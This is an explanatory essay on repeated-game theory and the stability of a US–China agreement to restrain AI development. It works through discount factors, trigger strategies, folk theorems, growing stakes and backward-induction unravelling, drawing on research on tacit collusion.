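# Growing stakes in repeated games and the stability of mutual AI restraint

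## Restraint as a repeated game

Mutual AI restraint is an arrangement in which two rival states each develop artificial intelligence more slowly, or to a lower level, than they could, on condition that the other does the same. Analysts usually have the United States and China in mind. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others choose, treats such a bargain as a repeated game, in which two players choose round after round and each can respond to what the other did before. A state that breaks the bargain may gain immediately, but it then loses the other's restraint. AI complicates this because the stakes, meaning how much a state can win or lose in one round, rise as the technology becomes more capable. Whether rising stakes stabilize the bargain or break it depends on which gains and losses grow.

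### What the two sides would agree to

Two states could restrain AI development in several ways. They might cap the computing power used in any one training run, the long computation that produces an AI model from data. They might agree to a slower pace, with a fixed period of safety testing between generations of models. Or they might ban some systems outright, such as AI that launches cyberattacks without human direction.

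Formal models leave out most of this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the research organisation RAND, gives each of two countries only two options: a baseline strategy, and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Everyone in a textbook game can recognise a breach, but Oye (1985) noted in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different definitions of what would violate the terms of détente. A promise to develop AI "more slowly" would invite the same dispute, though a numerical cap on computing power would reduce it.

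If two companies made a deal of this kind, the injured one could sue, but states have no equivalent. The "anarchy" in Oye's title is the absence of any central authority above states. He concluded that states cannot guarantee their own promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher body. A treaty on AI would create legal obligations, but no police force could make Washington or Beijing switch off a data centre. The agreement therefore has to enforce itself, which means that at every date, including long after the signing, each side must do better by keeping to it than by breaking it, given how it expects the other to respond.

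### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gave it the payoffs that most textbooks now use. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
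|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, but the order of the numbers and the gaps between them matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing brings 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Axelrod's definition also requires mutual restraint to beat taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, because 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0.

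In the stag hunt, a group of hunters surrounds a stag and will catch it only if everyone stays in place. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit eats a little, and the others go hungry. In the payoffs above, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by holding back. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if the game is played only once, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So each side needs confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet only if a state thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least two-thirds.

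*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses two terms that distinguish the two games. "Greed" is the gain from racing instead of holding back when the rival holds back, and "fear" is the loss from holding back instead of racing when the rival races. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the stag hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 2, so fear alone can prevent mutual restraint.

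Whether competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is disputed. Abraham and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of getting there first, but acceleration by either side also creates a danger that both bear. In their model, the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the harm from that danger, and are ordered as in a stag hunt when the harm is greater.

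Both games assume that each state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, which may be false. A government convinced that it would win an open race, or that the dangers of AI are imaginary, may prefer racing, and then there is no mutually beneficial agreement for repeated play to sustain. Oye called this case Deadlock, and advised analysts who observe a conflict to consider it before asking why a common interest went unrealised.

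### Patience and punishment

A single round of a prisoner's dilemma gives players no reason to hold back, but the prospect of future rounds can. How strong that reason is depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes next round and 2.43 if it comes two rounds from now. Oye gave two reasons for discounting the future. Governments may value later benefits less, as leaders in their final term tend to, and the benefits may stop because the game itself changes. The chance that the game continues can be treated separately and multiplied by δ, so a state with δ = 0.9 that sees a 60 per cent chance of another round should weight that round at 0.54.

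The simplest way to connect the future to the present is the grim trigger, a strategy of holding back until the other side breaches and racing for ever afterwards. Suppose both states follow it. If neither breaches, each receives 3 now, 3δ in the next round, 3δ² in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaches gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because both sides now race. That is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

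3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so δ must be at least 0.5.

| δ | Value of holding back for ever | Value of breaching now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

The same condition works for any prisoner's dilemma. Let G be the temptation, what a state gains in one round by breaching while the other still holds back (here 5 − 3 = 2). Let W be the cooperation surplus, how much better off a state is per round under mutual restraint than under mutual racing (here 3 − 1 = 2). Restraint holds if

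G ≤ δW + δ²W + δ³W + … = W × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from one round of cheating, and the right side is the discounted value of the cooperation that the cheater loses from the next round onward. Solving for δ gives δ ≥ G/(G + W), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If restraint is the better choice in round 1, it is the better choice in every round, because the game never changes. A state considering a breach in round 40 faces the same payoff of 5 for breaching, the same string of 1s afterwards and the same endless future as it did in round 1.

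The threat behind the bargain is also credible, because once the rival races, the injured state gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. But both states would gain by restoring restraint after a breach, and a state that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from breaching. Under the grim trigger, a single false alarm also ends restraint for good.

Milder strategies avoid that but require more patience. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won among fourteen entries and won again in a second round with sixty-two. But a state can breach against tit for tat, accept one round of punishment, and breach again, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With the payoffs above, steady restraint matches or beats that pattern only if δ is at least two-thirds.

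All of this depends on an open-ended future. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Each can foresee that, so neither holds back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Oye thought this problem mattered little in international politics, because governments generally do not know when the last round will come.

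### What the folk theorem proves

The grim trigger is one of very many strategies for a repeated game. The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, describes which outcomes such strategies can sustain when players are patient enough. Friedman (1971) proved an early version in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). He showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-round game does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for ever after a breach. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) went further in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest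 payoff the other could hold it to. Their punishment lasts for a set number of rounds, during which each player plays to hold the other to that payoff.

For the prisoner's dilemma used here, the stronger theorem does not lower the δ needed for mutual restraint. A state can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no punishment can be harsher than the grim trigger. Below δ = 0.5, no strategy will keep both sides holding back in every round.

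Above δ = 0.5, the theorem shows that restraint is possible, not that it will happen. Mutual racing in every round remains an equilibrium at any value of δ. At δ = 0.9, so does taking turns, with one state racing while the other holds back. Rasmusen (1992) argues in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, equilibrium places "virtually no restrictions on observable behavior". Ten years of either racing or restraint between patient states would be consistent with the theory. The condition on δ is therefore more useful for ruling out restraint than for predicting it. Something outside the mathematics, such as a treaty, a habit or a shared scare, has to lead both sides to expect the same equilibrium.

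### From prisoners to states

Repeated games were applied to rival states early on. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, recalled that his interest in game theory grew out of a concern with international politics, above all the risk of nuclear war. In a short adaptation of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could arrive at arms control tacitly, without a treaty, once they knew they would be dealing with each other indefinitely. This required a durable relationship, or a large enough "shadow of the future", but not trust. He added that an arms control agreement is stable only if each side can detect violations before they pile up. In the terms used above, a round lasts as long as a rival takes to notice a move and answer it. A state that weights next year's payoff at 0.8 passes the 0.5 test if its rival catches breaches within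 a year, but fails it if detection takes four years, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Oye built the same idea into a general account of cooperation between states, based on the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. The small number of players favors restraint between two AI powers, if they really are the only two that matter.

Oye also set out conditions for applying the repeated-game model. States must expect to go on dealing with each other, which he thought was usually true. Payoffs must also not change substantially over time, a condition he called "quite restrictive". Yearly decisions about military budgets come close to meeting this second condition, because one year's spending changes the next year's options little. A surprise attack when attackers have the advantage does not meet it, because the attack changes what both sides can do afterwards. Such an attack therefore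 resembles a game with a single round.

AI development does not fit that second condition well. Abraham and colleagues object that the standard repeated game leaves out the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they treat as a one-time event that ends the game. The problem is more general, though, and starts well before any such event. A state deciding whether to breach in round 40 would face a more capable technology than in round 1, with different values of G and W, so a single check no longer settles whether restraint holds in every round. The analysis therefore has to drop the assumption that every round is the same game, and the condition for restraint has to include how fast the temptation and the surplus each grow.

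## When growing stakes strengthen restraint and when they weaken it

Call the present round 0, and let G(t) and W(t) be the temptation and the cooperation surplus t rounds from now. Under the grim trigger, restraint holds in round t if

G(t) ≤ δW(t+1) + δ²W(t+2) + δ³W(t+3) + …

The agreement is stable only if this condition holds in every round. Its right side starts with the next round's surplus, so any growth between this round and the next directly affects whether it holds. Economists use the same test for price-fixing. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra, 2003) requires the discounted losses from cheating to be at least as large as the one-period gain at every date.

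### Three ways for stakes to grow

Take G(0) = W(0) = 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and suppose that every payoff grows by 50 per cent a round, so that 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 7.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 0 in round 1. A state with δ = 0.4 would breach in a constant game, where the threshold is 0.5. Here, next round's surplus is 1.5 times the present one, and discounting it by 0.4 leaves 0.6 times the present one. The surplus in the round after that counts for 0.36 times the present one, and so on. The state therefore holds back, as a state with δ = 0.6 would in a constant game. The effective discount factor is the product of the discount factor, the growth factor and the chance each round that the game continues. If that chance is 80 per cent, the effective discount factor drops to 0.48 and restraint fails.

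Growth of this kind helps restraint at every date, because temptation and surplus stay in the same proportion. Similarly, Capuano (2002) found that, other things equal, growing demand lowers the discount factor firms need to sustain collusion. Shrinking stakes weaken restraint. If stakes halve each round, even a patient state with δ = 0.9 has an effective discount factor of 0.45 and breaches.

The formula breaks down when growth is fast and states are patient. With δ = 0.9 and 50 per cent growth, the effective discount factor is 1.35, so each later round is worth more today than the one before it. The sum on the right is then infinite, which implies that restraint survives any temptation. This implausible result is a reason to doubt that stakes could grow that fast for ever, rather than to expect such restraint from governments.

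Now suppose that only the temptation grows, again by 50 per cent a round, while the surplus stays at 2. With δ = 0.9, a breach loses future cooperation worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, whenever it happens. The temptation is 2 in round 0, 3 in round 1, 15.2 in round 5 and 22.8 in round 6, where the condition fails. More patience delays the failure only a little. At δ = 0.99 the loss is 198, eleven times as large, but the temptation exceeds it in round 12.

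The surplus could stay flat while AI becomes far more valuable, because it is the difference between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing. If those payoffs rise from 3 and 1 a round to 30 and 28, the surplus is still 2. The example also assumes that the victim's loss grows with the breacher's gain, as it might if the gain were military. If the victim's payoff stayed at 0, then from round 2 the two states would do better by taking turns racing than by both holding back, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma by Axelrod's definition.

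In the remaining case, both temptation and surplus grow by 50 per cent a round until round 5 and then level off. From round 5 onward, a state with δ = 0.4 is back in a constant game, and it fails the test because restraint had depended on further growth. Both sides of the condition are 7.6 times larger than in a constant game that began in round 0, so the result is the same.

The table gives the future loss from a breach divided by the temptation. Restraint passes the test when the figure is at least 1.

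| Round | Both grow for ever (δ = 0.4) | Only temptation grows (δ = 0.9) | Both grow until round 5 (δ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 9.00 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.67 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The figures in the last two columns assume that restraint would otherwise last forever. But it would eventually break down, and if both sides foresee this, restraint can fail earlier than the table shows.

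It is tempting to ask whether the stakes grow faster than states discount the future, but this comparison settles the matter only when temptation and surplus grow together. Suppose instead that the temptation grows by a factor g each round and the surplus by a factor w. As long as δw is below 1, restraint holds in round t if

G(t)/W(t) ≤ δw/(1 − δw).

The right side is fixed, but the left side, the ratio of temptation to surplus, is multiplied by g/w every round. If the temptation grows faster than the surplus, the left side therefore eventually exceeds the right. Suppose δ = 0.75, the temptation grows by 50 per cent a round and the surplus grows by 20 per cent. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 and the right side is 9. The ratio rises by a quarter each round and reaches 9.3 in round 10, so the agreement fails. Greater patience would delay the failure but not prevent it, as long as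 the effective discount factor stays below 1.

Restraint can become possible later if the surplus grows faster than the temptation. If the temptation stays at 2 and the surplus grows by 10 per cent a round, a state with δ = 0.4 fails the test in rounds 0 to 2 and passes from round 3. Two governments that cannot make a bargain today might be able to make it in a few years. All of these results depend on growth continuing, so what each side expects to happen after the peak matters as much as the growth rates.

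### Price wars in booms

Much of this reasoning comes from research on tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an enforceable contract. Each firm can gain by undercutting the others, who can respond with a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner studied how fluctuating demand affects such an arrangement in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), published in 1986 as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*.

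In their main model, N identical firms with a constant unit cost set prices in each of infinitely many periods. Demand varies randomly and independently from period to period, and the firms observe it before they set prices. If any firm undercuts the others, all N firms price at cost in every later period and earn no profit.

A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market. If each of N firms was earning a profit of π, the cheater earns almost Nπ, a gain of almost (N − 1)π. A boom raises π and so raises the temptation to cheat. It doesn't change the punishment, which is the loss of average future profits and doesn't depend on today's demand. Above a certain level of demand, the temptation at the monopoly price is greater than the punishment.

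The firms respond by colluding less. They lower the price just enough that taking the others' share is not worth a price war to any of them, and the further demand rises above the cutoff, the lower the price goes. An outsider might think the cartel had collapsed, although nobody had cheated. Rotemberg and Saloner cited railroads, car makers and cement producers as evidence.

They also considered firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one. When demand is above the cutoff, these firms stop colluding altogether. This lowers their average profits, so they have less to lose from punishment and can collude in fewer states of demand than firms that can also set prices in between.

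The same thing can happen to two states. Suppose that stakes in each round are equally likely to be normal (G = W = 2) or doubled (G = W = 4), and that δ = 0.55. If both states held back fully in every round, the average surplus would be 3, and a state that breached would lose future surplus worth 3 × 0.55/0.45, or about 3.7. That is enough to deter a breach in a normal round, but not in a high-stakes one. If the agreement lapses in high-stakes rounds, the average surplus falls to 1 and a breach forfeits only about 1.2, so restraint fails in normal rounds as well.

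The agreement can survive if the two states hold back only partially in high-stakes rounds. If the temptation and the surplus both shrink in proportion, each is about 3.1 in those rounds at 79 per cent of full restraint. The average surplus is then about 2.6, and a state that breaches loses about 3.1, so restraint holds in both kinds of round. An agreement that both sides deliberately loosen when the temptation is greatest can therefore be more stable than one with a single strict rule. However, the proportionality is an assumption, and a slightly looser limit on AI might reduce the temptation by much less than this.

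Higher demand can reduce the incentive to cheat, as in an example by Rotemberg and Saloner where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Limits on production can have the same effect, as Fabra noted in reviewing earlier work, because a cheater already producing at capacity cannot serve the customers it wins. A state that lacks the chips to exploit a breach would be in a similar position.

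### Rising and falling demand

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, dropped the assumption that today's demand reveals nothing about tomorrow's. Demand in their model follows a regular cycle with a single peak, and the firms know the cycle in advance. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms have the most trouble colluding in recessions, because a price war then costs them little in forgone profits. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

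For example, stakes might repeat the cycle 2, 4, 6, 4, with G and W both equal to the stake in each round and δ = 0.5. The stakes are 4 twice in each cycle, once on the way up and once on the way down. On the way up, the next rounds bring 6, 4, 2 and 4, and a breach forfeits 4.8 in discounted surplus if restraint would otherwise continue. On the way down, the next rounds bring 2, 4, 6 and 4, and a breach forfeits 3.2. The temptation is 4 both times, so a state would hold back on the way up and breach on the way down.

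These findings seem to contradict Rotemberg and Saloner's partly because the two papers use "boom" differently. Rotemberg and Saloner meant a period of high demand, while Haltiwanger and Harrington meant one of rising demand. As Fabra pointed out, if demand is random from one period to the next, an unusually good period is normally followed by a worse one, so firms in a Rotemberg and Saloner boom expect demand to fall. In both models, collusion is fragile when demand is high compared with what firms expect later.

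We can therefore infer little about restraint from a high level of AI capability alone. A breakthrough that both governments regard as a one-time jump would resemble Rotemberg and Saloner's boom, because it would raise the gain from breaking restraint now without raising the value of future cooperation. Progress that both expect to continue would resemble the rising half of Haltiwanger and Harrington's cycle. Bagwell and Staiger's *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) studies an intermediate case, a market that switches at random between fast and slow growth. It finds that collusive prices may rise in fast phases if fast growth tends to be followed by more fast growth, and may fall in them if it tends to be followed by slow growth.

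Haltiwanger and Harrington's result also depends on how the surplus behaves. *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle* (Khan and Strathearn, 2018) studies a variant of their model in which firms choose output and the size of the market determines both the temptation and the surplus. Let a be the price at which nobody would buy and c the cost of making one unit. With two firms, a cheater gains (a − c)²/64 in one period, and each firm earns (a − c)²/72 more per period from collusion than from competition. The temptation is always nine-eighths of the surplus, so growth in demand multiplies both by the same factor and helps collusion as balanced growth helped the state with δ = 0.4.

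Fabra showed how this proportion can fail to hold. A price war hurts a cheater only if its rivals can produce enough to flood the market. When firms have little spare capacity, they cannot do that in a boom, and the cheater still earns good profits while being punished. The loss from cheating can then shrink even as collusive profits rise, which makes collusion harder to sustain in booms. In one of her examples, demand at a price of zero rises from 160 units to 200 and falls back again over eight periods. Collusion is hardest to sustain from the peak onward if each firm can make more than 45 units, and while demand is rising if each can make less. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) lets firms choose their own capacity and finds a similar reversal in prices when capacity is expensive enough.

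This matters for the growing-stakes condition because W depends on how bad mutual racing is as well as how good mutual restraint is. If AI becomes so lucrative that a state does well even in an open race, the threat of an open race loses its force. Forecasts of AI's economic value therefore cannot show whether restraint will become easier unless they separate the value both sides could have under restraint from the value they could have without it.

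### Changing patience

The discount factor can fluctuate too. In *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2007) kept demand constant and let the firms' common discount factor change at random each period, with firms seeing its current value before they set prices. His main example is the interest rate, but he noted that the discount factor may also depend on the chance that a product becomes obsolete and on the time it takes to detect cheating. Both have counterparts in an AI agreement.

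"Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations" (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that firms can collude more when the discount factor is higher and less when it is more volatile, even if its average stays the same. When firms are impatient, they have to lower their prices to keep one another from cheating. They cannot make up the loss when they are very patient, because they cannot earn more than a monopoly does. Volatility therefore lowers average profits, which weakens the threat of a price war in every period.

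Under his formulas, two firms whose discount factor averages 0.6 can charge the monopoly price in every period if the factor is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 0.7. If it ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 instead, they can do so only when it is above about 0.41, and at 0.3 they can sustain only 73 per cent of monopoly profits. If the average were below 0.5, they could not collude at all, even when they were most patient.

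States would probably have the same problem. Elections, leadership struggles and military crises can make a government suddenly care less about next year, and an agreement that works on average may not survive such years unless it allows some slack. But Dal Bó drew the discount factor independently each period, whereas a government's impatience tends to last for more than one round. He cautioned that his results may not hold if the discount factor follows a more general random process.

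He also found that changes in patience and changes in demand affect collusion differently. High demand today makes collusion harder and high demand tomorrow makes it easier, so the net effect depends heavily on how demand in the two periods is related. A high discount factor helps collusion in both periods. Similarly, anything that makes two governments more patient for a long time would help restraint, whereas a long rise in the value of AI helps only if the surplus from restraint keeps pace with the temptation to defect.

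### When a breach changes the game

In all of these models, demand or patience changes by itself and the firms only react. An AI race is different because a state that breaches also advances the technology, and so changes the stakes of the next round. Game theorists use the term stochastic game for a game that moves between situations, called states, depending on chance and on what the players do. (These "states" are conditions of the game, such as the level that AI has reached, and not countries.)

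Restraint then requires that the temptation be no greater than δ times the difference between the value of the future from the situation that follows restraint and its value from the situation that follows a breach. Suppose that, in the constant game, a breaching country's head start raises its later payoff from 1 a round to 2. The country now loses 1 a round by breaching instead of 2, so the discount factor needed for restraint rises from 0.5 to two-thirds, although the immediate temptation has not changed.

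Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) proved that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in stochastic games, much as they can in ordinary repeated games, even though they have many more ways to deviate. This result supports restraint only when the starting situation does not matter in the long run, which the theorem assumes. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (2009) extended the result to players who see only imperfect signals of what the others did. It used one version of this requirement, that no single player can stop the game from moving among all of its situations. The other players can then make sure that today's situation has little effect on the distant future.

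AI development probably violates that requirement. A laboratory cannot undo the discovery of a training method, and two countries that have built very capable systems are unlikely to lose the knowledge of how to build them. One breach could therefore have permanent effects, in which case Dutta's theorem does not guarantee that patience is enough to sustain restraint.

The theorem also describes a limit in which players become extremely patient while the speed of change stays the same. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* points out that the time between changes then shrinks to zero relative to the players' patience. A decade of AI progress would count for almost nothing. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead let the players act more and more often while keeping both their patience over calendar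 time and the speed of change fixed. What the players can sustain then typically depends on where they start. This is closer to the case of two governments that can learn, with good intelligence services, to catch breaches within days but cannot make themselves care more about the 2040s. Restraint might be sustainable between them at one level of AI capability and not at another.

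## Why an expected breakdown can undo restraint today

When only the temptation grows, by 50 per cent a round, a state with δ = 0.9 passes the test for restraint up to round 5 and fails it in round 6. The test assumes that every round is followed by unbroken restraint, worth 18. But both governments can do the same calculation and will see that restraint cannot last indefinitely.

### Working back from round 6

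In round 6 a state gains 22.8 by breaching and can lose at most 18 as a result. The gain is larger in every later round, so neither state will hold back from round 6 on. In round 5 a breach gains 15.2, less than the 18 a state would lose if restraint were otherwise going to continue. But both states will race from round 6 whatever happens in round 5, so a state loses nothing by breaching, and both race in round 5 too. They then have no future restraint to protect in round 4, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 0, when a breach gains only 2.

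Restraint fails in round 0, even though it passed the original test there by a factor of nine. The agreement never starts, or it ends in round 3 if the two governments realize only then how the temptation will grow. Either way, it does not weaken gradually as round 6 approaches. The collapse can happen without any change in the technology that year.

The agreement fails even if the temptation grows more slowly. At 1 per cent a round, the temptation would not exceed 18 until round 221, but both states would still race in round 0.

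The same reasoning rules out restraint in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. It applies here because, although the game never ends, there is a last round in which restraint could work. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example of an endless game in which payoffs stay fixed and patience falls slowly towards a discount factor of 0.5. The surplus is 2 a round, so the future is eventually worth only about 2. If the temptation is 3, the only equilibrium is racing in every round, however slowly patience falls. If the temptation is 2, the value of the future never falls below it, and patient players can sustain restraint.

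### What the argument assumes

The one-round game must have a single equilibrium, mutual racing, so that the two states have no choice about how to behave once restraint has failed. Their only options must be full restraint and full racing. Each must take any gain, however small. All this, including the date when restraint fails, must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

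The last requirement is demanding because each step back in time adds a layer to what one government must believe about the other's beliefs. Unravelling from round 6 takes a handful of layers, but unravelling from round 221 takes more than two hundred. People in laboratory experiments usually cooperate for a while in games of known length, so they do not seem to reason this way.

Theorists have relaxed each assumption, and Benoît and Krishna showed that many of the resulting ways to avoid unravelling share a mechanism. They divide a long game into its main part and an end-game, and find that cooperation survives if players can threaten one another with a bad enough outcome in the end-game. The threat can be small compared with the total stakes of the game, because it only has to stop the unravelling from starting.

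### Something left to lose at the end

Such a threat can come from a one-round game with more than one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough finite repetition of such a game can give players close to any feasible average payoff that is at least what each could guarantee itself. The players agree to finish with the better equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and with the worse one otherwise. Since both are equilibria, no player gains by departing alone from either.

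Two states could get this from a second issue. Suppose they also play the stag hunt from the first section over something like shared shipping rules, and get 4 each a round if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. They agree to abandon the shipping rules for good if either breaches on AI. At δ = 0.9, a state that breaches in any round then loses 18 in discounted future shipping payoffs, whatever becomes of AI restraint. A breach in round 5 gains only 15.2, so restraint lasts through round 5 and ends in round 6, as the original test implied.

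The United States and China have plenty of business with each other besides AI, so they could in principle use this approach. But the threat in the example has a fixed size while the temptation grows, so it extends restraint by only six rounds. Carrying it out would also require the two governments to permanently wreck a useful arrangement that both would gain by restoring.

### Doubt about the rival

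Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the single equilibrium but assumed that player A sees a small chance that player B can only play tit for tat. B is in fact an ordinary calculating player. If B races after A has held back, A learns that B is not limited to tit for tat, and both then race to the end. So while many rounds remain, B does better to imitate tit for tat, and A does better to hold back in return.

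Kreps and colleagues put a limit on how many rounds before the end racing can begin. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discounting and a 10 per cent doubt, neither side races while more than 63 rounds remain, excluding equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium. In a game of 1,000 rounds, restraint would last for at least the first 937. The limit does not depend on the length of the game, and they thought it was loose, so restraint may last longer. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that the model predicted play well in a laboratory test.

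Even if A knows that B is calculating, B has a reason to keep pretending otherwise as long as it is unsure whether A knows, and A has a reason to play along. Kreps and colleagues showed that the same holds with any number of further layers of this uncertainty. The unravelling returns only if it is common knowledge that B is calculating.

In a second version of the model, each player suspects that the other may have stag hunt payoffs, meaning that it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its opponent. This is easier to imagine between governments, since each might suspect that the other is privately frightened of AI. Restraint can then last until near the end if the suspicion is mutual and each side expects the other to cooperate, but racing throughout is still an equilibrium.

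Kreps and colleagues kept payoffs constant, so their reputation argument is weaker when the temptation to breach grows. Suppose a state were certain that its rival would answer restraint with restraint until round 5 and race from round 6. By breaching in round 3, the state would gain 6.75 and lose only the surplus of rounds 4 and 5, which is worth 3.4. It would therefore breach in round 3 despite its certainty. A reputation is worth protecting only if many rounds remain before restraint is expected to fail, which requires short rounds and therefore quick detection.

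### States that ignore small gains

*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) models firms that settle for getting close to their best replies. A cartel of such firms can last for any given length of time if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, because cheating in the last round brings only one round's gain, which is tiny when averaged over the industry's life. With only two states, the condition on length would be easy to meet.

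Benoît and Krishna report the objection that a gain that is negligible on average may be large in total, and larger still compared with what remains to be earned near the end. This objection is hard to answer when the temptation to breach grows. If each government ignored any gain below 5, restraint would last through round 2, when a breach gains 4.5, and end in round 3. For restraint to last through round 5, a government would have to pass up a gain worth more than five rounds of payoffs from mutual restraint. Bureaucratic inertia or a dislike of breaking promises might sustain an agreement through its early years, but is unlikely to outweigh a gain that large.

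### An uncertain date

Governments do not know in which year restraint would fail, but this uncertainty does not always protect restraint today. If both are sure that it will fail by round 10, they can reason back from that round to the present. If it might fail in any round, with no latest date, the risk works like the chance that the game ends, which the effective discount factor already includes.

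Uncertainty about whether the temptation will keep growing can preserve restraint for a time. Suppose that in round 3 the temptation might stay at 6.75 permanently or keep growing by 50 per cent a round, and that round 4 will show which. If it stays at 6.75, restraint can last, and a government that breached in round 3 will have lost 18 by doing so. A breach in round 3 therefore isn't worthwhile as long as both governments think the chance of a plateau is at least 37.5 per cent, and restraint holds in the earlier rounds as well. If the temptation grows again in round 4, both race immediately. Two governments that disagree with their own advisers about how far AI will advance are in roughly this position.

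The dates may also be known without being common knowledge. Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in Repeated Games* that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. In his construction, the players know the number exactly with probability close to 1, and otherwise know it to within a fixed margin.

In Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), each of two players privately knows the date by which it will leave, and the game ends when the first one does. A player that cooperates loses P and gives the other R. If the dates are unrelated, a player one round from its last still cooperates, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will cooperate next round if neither has breached. This reason to cooperate is weaker if the two dates may coincide. With P = 1 and R = 3, simple trigger strategies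 fail once the chance that the players share a date reaches 50 per cent. More complicated strategies, in which players begin to breach at random as their date nears, still allow a long period of cooperation unless the players are certain to share a date, provided the end is likely to be far enough off.

AI looks like Salmi's harder case. The date when restraint is expected to break down depends on a technology that both states can watch, so their estimates will be close. But each keeps its forecasts secret and cannot be sure what the other has concluded, and the theory requires only that uncertainty. Of the ways discussed so far that restraint could survive an expected breakdown, this one seems the most likely to apply. It is also fragile, because a public event that convinced everyone of the same date would end the uncertainty at once.

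### Restraint by degrees

The last assumption to drop is that restraint is all or nothing. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the discount factor falls towards zero, as it would if the chance of another round approached zero. If players choose from a fixed list of separate actions and the one-round game has a single equilibrium, cooperation unravels completely. If they can adjust their actions smoothly, some cooperation survives as long as the discount factor does not fall too fast. This condition is lenient enough that a discount factor that halves every round satisfies it, though one that is squared every round does not.

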